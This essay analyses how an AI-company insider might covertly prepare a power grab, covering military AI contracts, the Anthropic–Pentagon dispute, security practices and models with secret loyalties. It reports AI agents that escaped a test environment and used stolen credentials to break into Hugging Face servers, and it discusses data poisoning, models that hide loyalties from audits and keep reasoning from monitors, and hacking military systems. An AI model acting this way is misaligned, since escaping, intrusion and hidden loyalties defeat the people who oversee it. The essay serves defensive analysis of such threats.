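The United States military is buying AI quickly and from many companies. On 1 May 2026 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the War Department, announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. According to the department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, the companies will put their AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use", to combine data and help personnel make decisions. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes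 deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) explains that one of these networks holds information up to the secret level.

Companies have ordinary reasons to sign these contracts. The government pays, its business reassures other customers, and many executives believe their country should have the best technology. The department's own reason, given in the announcement, is that American leadership in AI is "indispensable to national security". A chief executive who wanted to place models in the military for a bad purpose could give the same reason.

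Outsiders can more easily see that a contract exists than what happens under it. Federal News Network noted that it wasn't clear how the department would use the new tools. In July, *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), from Senator Warren's office, raised concerns about misuse and about how little Congress and the public were learning about the use of these systems. This secrecy is lawful and unrelated to any plot, but it leaves fewer people who could notice something odd.

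It is also hard to judge how deeply the military has integrated AI into its work. The department says that more than 1.3 million people used its GenAI.mil platform in five months and deployed hundreds of thousands of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). But *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an unnamed official who said in September that they couldn't build agents on the platform or connect it to an inbox, and got more done at home on a private subscription. One official's account doesn't refute the department's figures, but a platform can have many users without the military depending on it deeply.

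### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best available test of how much leverage a supplier gains over the government, because the relationship went from close cooperation to a ban within months and the court case put both sides' documents on the record. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts.

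American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. After 18 months of vetting, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance. In July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years, and in August a separate deal offered a government version of Claude to all three branches of the federal government. Defence contractors also built Claude into their own products. Even the full $200 million is less than 2% of what Anthropic earned in the second quarter of 2026 alone. A contract can therefore give a company a large presence in government without much affecting its finances.

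In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet do either safely. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include an "any lawful use" clause. When he met Amodei on 24 February, he said that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power over" his department. Two days later Amodei wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted.

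On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might spy on or sabotage the government, and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. Anthropic sued in two courts. In August the one in California ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for its criticism. In September the other, a federal appeals court in Washington, considered a different law and found that Hegseth had acted within his powers, with one judge dissenting. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and that the case was still open in November.

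Observers disagree about who should have the final say. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that the military cannot plan properly if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. Vincent (2026) reports in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* that seventeen former officials told the appeals court its ruling would "threaten all defense contractors". In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has overturned pro-executive rulings before.

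The episode suggests that dependence on a supplier is real but temporary. At the February meeting Hegseth threatened to blacklist Anthropic, but he also raised the possibility of using emergency powers to force it to keep supplying Claude, which makes sense only if the military badly wanted the product. The Pentagon then banned other contractors from using Claude but required Anthropic to keep providing it for up to six months afterwards. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, later called it a mistake to have been "solely reliant on one model". But by 10 September, a little over six months after the ban, he estimated that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers. Michael had an interest in making the move sound easy, and replacing a model that analyses documents is surely simpler than replacing one that runs weapons. Even so, a plotter who counted on the government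 being unable to do without one company would have been wrong in 2026.

A contract also doesn't give the supplier control over its models once the customer has them. The government's case initially relied on the claim that Anthropic had a back door into its deployed models. By August the government had dropped this claim, and the court found it undisputed that no such access existed. Anthropic can't directly see how the military uses Claude, and it can't enforce its usage policy by technical means because the policy is only a contract term. If the chief executive of such a supplier decided to seize power, the contract alone would not let him give orders to the military's AI.

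The insider would need models that were already loyal to him when they were delivered. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, but that also means nobody can fully inspect the alternatives. Forethought warns that a secret loyalty may need to be prevented long before the military starts buying, while a company is still developing its own internal systems. The loyalty would have to be built in covertly, but the company's sales staff could then sell the models without further deception, because they would believe everything they told the customer.

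The dispute also shows why arguments over terms of use are a poor sign of bad intentions. Anthropic's two restrictions limited what the government could do with Claude, and defending them in public lost the company its place on the classified networks. Someone trying to get secretly loyal models into the military would have had good reason to accept the customer's terms without arguing.

### Does being legal make these steps safe for a plotter?

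Steps that break no law are still risky for a plotter, because growth on this scale attracts opponents long before anyone suspects a crime, and they, like the police, can stop a power grab. Rivals respond by building more themselves. Regulators may worry about monopoly, and auditors may want to look more closely at a company as it becomes more important. A government may decide that a supplier has become too important to be allowed to disagree with it.

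Rivals have responded the most visibly so far. According to Epoch AI, Meta overtook Amazon for the largest AI data centre in February 2026, Amazon regained the lead in March, and Meta took it back in May. Colossus 2 has since overtaken both. Google and Meta each plan sites for 2027 or 2028 that would be larger than any running today. A company that tried to win by size alone would have to keep outspending several of the world's richest firms, some of which might also be its suppliers.

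Customers can protect themselves by buying from several suppliers. The Pentagon says it wants to avoid being locked in to one company, and Michael explained that the best model changes every month or even every week. He was worried about falling behind rather than about disloyal software, but using several suppliers is also one of Forethought's main recommendations for preventing a coup. A plotter in one company would then control only some of the systems, and models from the other companies might detect or resist what those systems did.

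Having eight suppliers gives less protection than it might seem to. Only three of the eight companies on the Pentagon's list, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, are among the five developers in Epoch AI's table, and some of the others are better known for chips or cloud services. Suppliers can also depend on each other. Google, for example, rents computing power from SpaceX. And a plotter might not need to control most of the military's systems. Forethought notes that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces couldn't intervene. That danger is some way off, because it requires autonomous weapons to be widely used, and the May agreements describe tools for handling data and supporting decisions.

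A determined executive could also tell anyone alarmed by the company's growth that if it slows down, a competitor or China will get there first. This is often true, which makes it good cover. Judges have been receptive to related arguments. When the Washington appeals court refused in April to suspend the ban on Anthropic, it said it was reluctant to manage how the military obtained vital AI during an active conflict. Forethought expects military competition to create strong pressure to deploy AI quickly, and thinks people may dismiss warnings about coups as theoretical. In Kastner's story, the CEO's side uses the fear of falling behind to justify its merger.

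However, if fear of China persuades Washington to approve one company's data centres and contracts, it will usually persuade Washington to approve its rivals' as well. The plotter then gets more compute but not the larger lead that a power grab needs. The same fear would help a plotter much more if the government backed a single national project, or if costs rose until only one company could keep up. Forethought points out that frontier AI looks in some ways like a natural monopoly, a business in which one large firm can serve everyone more cheaply than several can. So far, though, the spending of 2026 has produced several very large companies and no clear winner.

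Open growth also creates a risk for a plotter, because each landlord, lender and government customer is an outsider who knows something about how the company normally behaves. Once the plotter started on something that had to stay hidden, some of these outsiders would be well placed to discover it. A cloud company might notice an unusual pattern of use, and military testers might find a model behaving in a way that its maker couldn't explain.

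## How could restricting models and tightening security also prepare a power grab?

Tighter security limits who can use an AI company's best models and who can see what others do with them, whereas growth brings more outsiders into contact with the company. Those limits could help a plotter as much as extra compute, because fewer people could see the leaders' work and discover the plot.

AI companies have strong ordinary reasons for security. Some models are so good at hacking or biology that a criminal could do great harm with them. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that hold what it learned in training, can run it without the developer's safeguards. Rivals and foreign spies want to know how companies train their models. A responsible company therefore limits the release of dangerous models, keeps some for internal use, divides information among teams and investigates leaks.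 There is no evidence that anyone at the companies discussed here does these things to prepare a power grab.

### Delayed and limited release

In April 2026 Anthropic refused to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that the model could find "tens of thousands of vulnerabilities" that the best human bug hunters would struggle to find, and could write the code to exploit them. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that in later tests a Mythos model needed only 31 minutes to write an attack on an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows. Giving such a model to everyone at once would have been reckless.

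Nine weeks after the April announcement, Anthropic launched a successor in two versions, described in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, has safeguards that pass questions on some risky topics to a weaker model. Mythos 5 lifts some of those safeguards for a small group of organisations that defend computer systems or run infrastructure. They got it through Project Glasswing, a programme in which Anthropic works with the US government. By June it had about 200 partners in more than 15 countries, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude 'Fable 5' Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5*. Organisations doing cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for the latest Mythos through two verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

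OpenAI similarly slowed the release of its Astra model in August over possible hacking risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In September it said it would release Astra broadly but at first limit the strongest hacking capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

Limited release stops the general public, criminals and most rivals from using a model's full abilities, but it doesn't restrict vetted partners or the company itself. eWeek reports that Anthropic's own scientists used the unrestricted Mythos 5 to speed up protein design about tenfold. Such access is to be expected, since the company has to test its own models and has good reason to do useful research with them. But it also lets a developer's staff use a model earlier than everyone else and with fewer limits.

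The partners can check what the model can do, but not what the company does with its own copy. Mostly, the company monitors its customers. Under its terms at the June launch, Anthropic would keep records of outside customers' use of both models for 30 days, even for customers who previously had an agreement that it would keep none, according to WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Unveils Claude Fable 5 as a Mythos Class AI Model* (2026). Such records help a company catch misuse, but no customer would expect to see similar records of what Anthropic's executives did with the model.

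Even so, limited release on these terms would not help a plotter much. Access is far from exclusive when 200 organisations can use the model, and Forethought recommends that companies share their capabilities with several independent groups to prevent exclusive access. Nine weeks is also a short head start, although it would matter more if AI were rapidly speeding up its own development.

A plotter might gain more from deciding who gets access, because they could then reward allies and shut out critics. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that investors and executives complained that access decisions were ad hoc and asked for clear rules. Part of their complaint was about the government. When the government is involved, it can also see who gets a model, but the public may not be able to.

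A company could end its exclusive access by publishing the weights. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports Amodei's argument that a developer that does this can no longer withdraw access, update the safeguards or prevent misuse. Supporters of open models consider this an advantage, because no single company can then control who uses them. Both sides are describing the developer's power to withdraw access, which it can use against political opponents as well as criminals.

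### Models that stay inside the company

Some models never reach even the vetted partners. In August 2026 Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2", which its staff used "heavily", alongside Mythos 5, for coding, longer agent tasks and generating data. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company had no plans to release it and said that it routinely trains exploratory versions that it never intends to sell. Model 2 was noticeably better for many internal tasks, but the improvement was smaller than the earlier jump from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos. At that point insiders probably had a somewhat better tool than the public, but hardly enough of an advantage to overpower a state.

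By November the gap seemed to have widened. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who said that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely, and people inside and outside the companies were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. The sources' claim about the models' abilities is easy to believe, because an Anthropic mathematician had just used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unproven for more than 150 years.

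Company leaders could gain exclusive access to the best models without anyone wanting it for a bad purpose. Some insiders want to keep models internal for safety reasons, so a chief executive who wanted exclusive access might not even have to suggest it. Other insiders think companies should stop training new models altogether. Both proposals sound cautious, but continuing to train models without releasing them increases the leaders' advantage over everyone else, while stopping training gives them nothing new.

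In response to Mills, OpenAI said that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility also covers how it uses its own models. Anthropic's answer is more relevant here because an internal-only rule protects people from criminals who might have used the model, but not from those who can still use it.

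Such a rule keeps everyone outside the company from using the model, including independent researchers who probe public models for strange behaviour. It exempts employees, or whichever employees the leadership chooses. That leaves the checking to staff, any evaluators the company invites, and regulators who receive reports such as the summaries California requires. A model with a secret loyalty would face far fewer testers than if it were on sale. A plotter who wanted loyal AI in the army or the civil service would still have to give outsiders some model eventually, but the internal model could have helped to train that one by then.

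Companies have to pay for compute, which ought to limit how much they can keep to themselves. But Mills describes one idea in which the strongest models stay inside the companies while outsiders get products built on them, for business, science or mathematics. A company could then keep earning money from a model that only insiders used directly.

Internal models may also refuse fewer requests. Researchers can't measure how dangerous a model is if it declines every dangerous request, and security staff may want it to attack the company's own systems to find weaknesses they can fix. These are good reasons to remove some refusals, but not all of them. A biologist may need a model that will discuss viruses, but doesn't need one that would help hide changes to the next model's training. Forethought recommends that AI systems used for AI research refuse to help anyone get around security or insert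 secret loyalties. An executive who asked for a model with no refusals would be asking for more than research requires, but a busy colleague might not notice.

### Need-to-know rules

Need-to-know rules give each team only the information its work requires, so a spy who recruits one engineer learns about only one part of the system. Banerjee and Aarne open their paper with a fictional attack in 2028, in which Chinese operatives take over several engineers' accounts, work out how the company filters its training data and use that knowledge to corrupt a coding model. The company takes nine months to find out. The operatives would have learned less if each account had given access to less information.

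Rules that limit access to other teams' work stop spies, thieves and curious employees, but they can also stop a safety researcher who wants to know what another team is training. They exempt the company's leaders, who need to see across teams to run the company and often decide where the boundaries between teams are. Employees who don't know what a project is for can't easily tell whether it is more secret than it needs to be. Someone such as an internal auditor would need to see several teams' work at once to check.

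Tighter security rules would help a plotter who relied on deniable steps, since fewer people could see all the plotter's requests together. A plotter might not have to tighten the rules, because information tends to spread poorly in any fast-growing company with thousands of employees. If AI systems did most of the work, a leadership that feared leaks could also run its most advanced project with a small trusted group. The rest of the staff might know little more than that the project existed.

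But divisions between teams also get in a plotter's way. An executive doesn't have to give a reason to look at training code that everyone can open. If access requires approval, though, the executive has to ask somebody, and a false reason leaves a record. Need-to-know rules therefore reduce the number of people who might notice a plot but increase the number of lies the plotter has to tell. Whether the plotter gains overall probably depends on whether the approval rules are enforced on executives.

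### Leak investigations and the dismissals at OpenAI

A company that restricts information needs a way to find out who breaks the rules. Leak investigations can stop employees who pass secrets to rivals, spies or the press, but they can also deter someone who has found evidence of wrongdoing from exposing it, especially by copying documents as Snowden did. The executives who order an investigation are unlikely to be its targets. The accused can challenge the findings only if the company shares them, and outsiders usually know even less.

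OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers shows how hard such cases are to judge. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into servers at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. On 1 October news came out that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, who was METR's technical contact at the company; Mikita Balesni, who also worked on the investigation; and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team.

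OpenAI first said that the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures", according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). It later told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations. On 9 October it added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026). It did not say publicly what each person had done. Employers often keep such details private, so its silence isn't evidence that the charges were false.

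In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny that they were the source of a press report about Astra being harder to monitor. Korbak said separately that OpenAI had told him, only verbally, that the problem was how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. The letter describes the Hugging Face investigation as unprecedented and says OpenAI was working out its policies as it went. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models possible to monitor. The letter states that senior people at OpenAI knew about this and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

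Wang's case concerned an executive's email account, which she had permission to use for recruiting. According to the letter, she asked the IT department to remove her access once she no longer needed it, but the department did not. When she opened a sensitive email by accident, she told the executive within minutes. ABC News quotes Balesni's view that OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

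The two accounts are easier to reconcile on what happened than on why. OpenAI's rules could have been clear for sensitive information in general but unclear for an investigation unlike any before it, and people can break a rule in good faith. But OpenAI could have issued the same brief statements whether it had found serious breaches or wanted to get rid of awkward employees. Outsiders don't have the evidence to tell which happened, and neither version involves a power grab.

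Wang's explanation also illustrates how good security practice can make a plot harder to discover by accident. An innocent person might discover one by opening the wrong email, which is less likely if the company promptly removes access people no longer need.

Korbak and colleagues warn that the dismissals have made their former coworkers afraid to speak. If that is true, it lowers the chance that any one employee would expose a plot, which is p in Grimes's formula. The evidence is mixed, though. The three published their letter within about a week of the first news reports, and it was widely covered. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". More than two dozen people then talked to Mills for the article published in late November. Some of them worked elsewhere, however, and it is much easier to share a general fear anonymously than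 to hand over proof of a crime. People at the leading companies were clearly still talking, but we can't infer from this whether they would have reported something more serious.

The researchers also worried that OpenAI might use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors less access. They urged the company to keep chief executive Sam Altman's September promise to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. If employees did become afraid to speak, these evaluators would be especially valuable because OpenAI can't fire them, though it can still decide whether to give them access.

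### Who can waive the rules?

A security measure can restrain a chief executive or serve one, depending on who administers it. If executives can grant themselves exceptions, replace the head of security or turn off logging of their own activity, the rules constrain everyone except the people best placed to seize power. Forethought therefore recommends security that is "robust against senior executives". This is unusual because companies normally design security to protect the business on behalf of the people who run it.

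Each of the four measures could take either form:

| Measure | Executives can waive it | It binds executives too |
|---|---|---|
| Limited release | They choose the outside users and can drop them at will | Several independent groups have access that executives can't withdraw alone |
| Internal models | They can remove refusals and logs for their own use | Refusals to help tamper with models apply to everyone, and someone outside their control reads the logs |
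| Need-to-know rules | They decide what reviewers may see | An independent auditor can look across all teams |
| Leak investigations | They choose the targets and judge the results | An independent body can review the evidence and hear the accused |

Binding measures would still let executives run the company. Banerjee and Aarne recommend strong access controls, programmes to detect insider threats, and tamper-proof logs. Logs can't physically stop a chief executive from using a model in secret. But if the chief executive can't edit them and an independent person reads them, unusual use will need an explanation, and a plotter would have to lie to the person checking.

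It's hard to make such rules last. An employee who is supposed to approve the chief executive's requests may be afraid to refuse, and somebody has to be able to override the controls in an emergency. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader might remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power. It has more confidence in safeguards that a leader can't remove alone, such as government oversight. It also suggests that leaders may consider seizing power only when they see a clear opportunity, in which case safeguards could prevent the temptation. That is plausible for an opportunist like the chief executive in Kastner's story, who collected permissions before he had decided to go ahead, but safeguards would do less to discourage someone who had wanted power from the start.

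### Why weaker security would not help

Although tight security can help a plotter, weak security would expose AI companies' models to many more people who might want to tamper with them. Banerjee and Aarne describe how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, working alone, planted malicious text in public code that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The text created a weakness that let users get past the model's safety rules. Banerjee and Aarne also cite experiments in which Anthropic researchers needed only 250 malicious documents to plant a hidden behaviour in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. A foreign intelligence service could do much more than one person, and might try to make a model secretly loyal to its own government.

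Weak security would help a disloyal executive too, as it does in Kastner's story. It would also make a power grab harder in one way, because no company would have exclusive access to the best model for long if rivals could steal it. But theft would give the model to hostile states and criminals, who would be unlikely to share it with the public or keep its safeguards. Sharing the model with several vetted groups, as Forethought proposes, would also end exclusive access, with much less risk.

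A better answer is to focus security more on preventing unauthorised changes to models. Banerjee and Aarne call this integrity and, as is standard, distinguish it from confidentiality, which means keeping information secret. Need-to-know rules and leak investigations mainly protect confidentiality, so they hardly hinder an executive who wants to alter a model rather than leak anything. Checks on training data and records of its origin protect integrity. They would make secret changes harder for both a foreign spy and a chief executive, provided the chief executive couldn't switch them off.

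Banerjee and Aarne think that confidentiality is getting more attention while integrity still gets too little, and they doubt that the market alone will correct this. If they are right, a company that buys security for ordinary commercial reasons will tend to get more confidentiality, which hides its leaders' work, than integrity, which restrains them, even if nobody there is planning a power grab.

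## Which part could not pass as business, and how long would it have to stay hidden?

A company can give true reasons for its data centres, contracts and security rules, but an insider who meant to seize power would eventually have to do something that no business needs. Forethought's scenarios point to three such acts: giving AI models a secret loyalty, taking over military systems, and building a private force. A plotter might need only one of these, and some would have to stay hidden much longer than others.

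### What would each act require?

A plotter who wanted to give a model a secret loyalty would need access to the company's training process, the skill to change it (or an AI system with that skill), and a way to get past the people and software that check for tampering. Researchers sometimes build disloyal models to practise detecting them, but they can tell their colleagues what they are doing. A plotter would have no innocent explanation for hiding a loyalty in a model the company was about to use or sell.

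The loyalty itself might be easier to explain away than the act of creating it. In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Kwon and colleagues mention a frontier model, already in public use, that systematically consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. A model can pick up deference to its makers by accident during training, so somebody who found a crude loyalty might suspect the training data before suspecting an executive. A loyalty that seemed designed to pass tests would be much harder to explain as an accident. Either way, the company would probably retrain the model, and the plot would fail even if nobody identified the plotter.

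Someone could take over military systems by supplying them with loyal models or by hacking them. The armed forces would first have to rely on weapons that can act without soldiers, and Forethought judged in 2025 that military systems were not yet autonomous or widespread enough for hacking to enable a coup. A hacker would also need far better cyber capabilities than the defenders. Forethought thinks one attacker might capture or disable many systems at once if a single company's AI had designed most of them in a hurry, because they would share weaknesses. Looking for those weaknesses can be legitimate work, because they have to be found before they can be fixed, but a supplier could not use that to justify keeping them secret in order to exploit them.

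In another of Forethought's illustrations, the plotters need no autonomous weapons. They break into the AI system that most officers use for advice and use it to tell all of them that a coup already has broad support. The officers then put up no serious opposition, for the same reason that soldiers once gave way to whoever held the radio station. But these plotters are senior officers with forces that can occupy government buildings, whereas an AI executive who fooled the same officers would still have no troops.

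A private army would be very hard to hide today. Forethought points out that building one takes many people a long time, and that a government would notice and stop it long before it could threaten the state. That could change if AI systems designed the weapons and robots built them, because there would be no human workers to reveal the project. In Forethought's illustration, a company openly builds factories and general-purpose robots, and its chief executive orders an army of tiny drones only when the government tries to break the company up. The factories have both civilian and military uses, so only the order is secret. However, no company today is in the position the illustration describes, with robots that can replace all its workers and a large lead over everyone else in AI.

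### How long is the covert phase?

A secret act has to stay hidden while it is carried out, and then until discovery would no longer matter. In *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, the chief executive gives the order in August 2027, and the loyalty is in place within weeks, by the time the next model is about to start work inside the company. But the AI doesn't get its hidden flaws into the military's autonomous weapons until late 2028, more than a year later.

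A lot could go wrong for the chief executive in that year. The loyal model has to pass its loyalty to its successor without alarming the alignment team, which checks that models have the intended goals. The successor then has to get past the rivals' audit and the Pentagon's checks on the code it writes for weapons. The employees who gave the chief executive his extra access could also find out at any point that there was never a spy inquiry.

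| Act | How long the act itself might take | How long the result must stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Giving models a secret loyalty | Weeks in Kastner's story | Until discovery could no longer undo it, more than a year in the story |
| Hacking military systems | Unknown for the preparation; the attack itself could be quick | Until the attack, and a routine repair could ruin the plan before then |
| Building a private force | Depends on how fast automated factories can change what they make | From the first weapon until the force is ready to use |

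These durations come from fiction and from reasoning about technology that doesn't exist yet, so they show only how the two periods relate.

One version of the reply to the sceptics is that only a brief final phase would need secrecy. That fits the drone factory well, because the chief executive can use the weapons almost as soon as they are made. It might also fit hacking, if the attacker found the weaknesses and used them in quick succession. It fits a secret loyalty less well, because the work takes a few weeks but the plotter can be found out for a year or more afterwards. A secret loyalty is also the act closest to what companies can already do, so the long concealment deserves more attention than the quick attack.

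It is debatable when the plotter in the story becomes safe. Kastner writes that the chief executive has reached an "essentially winning position" as soon as the next model is loyal to him, which would practically end the covert phase within weeks. But the rivals' audit comes about half a year later, and if it had found something, the government could presumably still have switched to another company's model. By the end of 2028, with the AI running factories and writing much of what people read, it is hard to see who could have reversed the result. A reasonable range for the covert phase in the story is therefore six to fifteen months, depending mostly on how far ahead the company is.

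The length of the concealment also depends on the speed of AI progress, which is extremely fast in this story. If the same events took three times as long, fifteen months of concealment would become nearly four years. The loyalty would then have to survive more rounds of training, more changes of staff, and detection methods invented after the plotter began. A slower timeline would probably make the concealment harder without changing the groundwork much.

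During this long wait, the plotter may have no accomplices who could confess out of guilt or let the secret slip while drunk. The greater risk is that someone examines the model, because other people can keep copies of it and test them as often as they like.

### Could a secret loyalty stay hidden that long?

A secret loyalty would be dangerous only if training produced the loyalty the plotter intended, the model could hide it, and the model had both the ability and the position to act on it.

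Training doesn't always produce what the trainer wants. After researchers trained models only on examples of insecure code, the models endorsed violence and the enslavement of humans in unrelated conversations. A plotter might aim for secret loyalty and get a model that behaves so strangely in the open that somebody investigates. But the small secret loyalties that researchers have built so far have mostly behaved as intended, so this may not be much of an obstacle.

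It is less certain that a model could hide its loyalty. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that simple secret loyalties have already escaped some audits. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* explains that the paper sorts loyalties by how many situations trigger them and how freely the model chooses what to do. A simple loyalty, in which the model does one fixed thing in response to one trigger, is at the narrow end. A power grab would probably need a loyalty near the broad end, with the model judging for itself when and how to help over many months, and researchers have hardly explored those. Such a loyalty would give auditors more behaviour to notice, but the model's judgement might also make it better at recognising tests.

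Defenders can watch a model more closely than they can watch a human spy, who can think in private and meet contacts in secret. A company can read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, record every message it sends, and deny it any private channel. These methods may stop working as models become more capable, especially if a model learns to keep incriminating thoughts out of its written reasoning.

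Even a well-hidden loyalty would achieve little in a model with limited capabilities. The model would probably have to do AI research without supervision, persuade people far better than any human can, or control robots and weapons. Automated research is likely to come first, and it would let a loyal model pass its loyalty on to its successors. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* notes that frontier models already serve millions of military personnel on classified networks and support military targeting. This access would be useful for spying, but it is still far from command of an army.

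Defenders also have some advantages that they would lack against an AI that developed bad goals by accident, because a person has to create a deliberate loyalty. An insider who uses AI systems for the technical work must tell them what to do, probably in ordinary language, and reading those requests is much easier than checking everything a very capable AI does in response. This doesn't help if the insider's conversations leave no record, as in Kastner's story.

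A deliberate loyalty has a beneficiary, and the list of plausible ones is short. Senior officials in America, allied countries and hostile states, together with the leaders of AI companies, might come to about 25 high-priority names. Adding every technical employee with access to training might bring the total to between 500 and 2,000. Auditors can test for loyalty to each of these people, which is far easier than searching for a hidden goal of any kind. A competent plotter would expect the obvious tests and train the model to pass them, so the tests would have to be very realistic.

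Defenders with as much skill and compute as the plotter may be able to build secret loyalties into models of their own and learn what traces the method leaves. The plotter will want a way to check that the loyalty has taken hold, and someone else might discover the same check. There may also be no reliable check, in which case the plotter would be trusting the model blindly.

Two companies' models are unlikely to be secretly loyal to the same person, so a government could give the same problem to models from several companies and investigate when their answers differed. This check helps less the further one company pulls ahead, as the failed audit in Kastner's story illustrates.

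Catching a plotter once may be enough to stop them. If investigators trace the loyalty to the person who planted it, the company can dismiss that person and prosecutors can bring charges. A goal that emerged by accident, by contrast, might emerge again in the next training run. Banerjee and Aarne list criminal prosecution as the consequence an insider would face, and fear of it might deter some people. Foreign spies would be harder to stop this way, since their government could send others.

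All five advantages are weaker against a chief executive, who may control the logs and the audits, than against a junior employee.

### When would the intention have to exist?

Someone who had wanted power for years could promote compliant people, keep the company's monitoring weak and collect permissions slowly, so that the covert acts would later meet less resistance. But each deniable step would leave a false explanation behind, and over several years the planner might confide in a friend or write something down. Even a planner who told nobody could be exposed if somebody noticed a pattern.

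An opportunist decides late to seize power. Kastner's chief executive founded his company hoping to cure cancer and fix the climate. He starts to think about secret loyalties only in July 2027, when he already has the compute, the automated workforce and the lead over his rivals. A journalist who interviewed every employee that spring would have found no plot, because there wasn't one. The conspiracy-size argument therefore doesn't apply to those years, and a clean record up to then would have been little evidence that the company was safe.

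Ordering the loyalty is also a smaller decision than deciding to become a dictator. He orders it in August because his chance is disappearing, and leaves "whether and how" to use it for later. Someone who would never agree to plan a coup might persuade himself to take this step as a precaution. By the time he decides what to use it for, the only part of the plot that required tampering with the company's systems has been finished for months.

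However, an opportunist who decides late shortens only the time before the act. Afterwards, the loyalty must stay hidden for as long as it would if he had planned it for a decade. He also has to work with whatever the company already has. Kastner's chief executive has about a month between the idea and the order, and the government takes away his special access before the end of the year. If OpenBrain had already required several people to approve such access, he would have had very little time to remove that rule without attracting attention.

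Forethought thinks that denying opportunists an easy chance might prevent most attempts, but it has no data to support "most", and a survey could not provide any. Kastner adds that a chief executive is less likely to take over if making AI safe proves so hard that the government has to coordinate a slowdown, because officials would then probably be overseeing the companies before the opportunity arose.

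### How many people would have to know?

Accomplices can do technical work for the plotter, grant access, or agree not to check what the plotter is doing. AI might soon do the technical work, but it can't so easily replace accomplices in the other two roles. Banerjee and Aarne describe an insider as limited to "individual access and expertise", and a capable AI system removes only the limit on expertise.

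AI is quickly taking over the work. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. In October, OpenAI's agents finished 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, as Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. OpenAI's agents did 3.1 days of work for every day of human work in the late summer, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, and 5.7 days by November, according to Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*.

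Neither headline figure means that one person could secretly retrain a frontier model. In Anthropic's figure, "leads" means Claude completes most of a task from a general request while people supervise, correct its course and approve the result. Those people could notice a strange request. Anthropic also reported that Claude did not work fully autonomously in any part of the research it measured.

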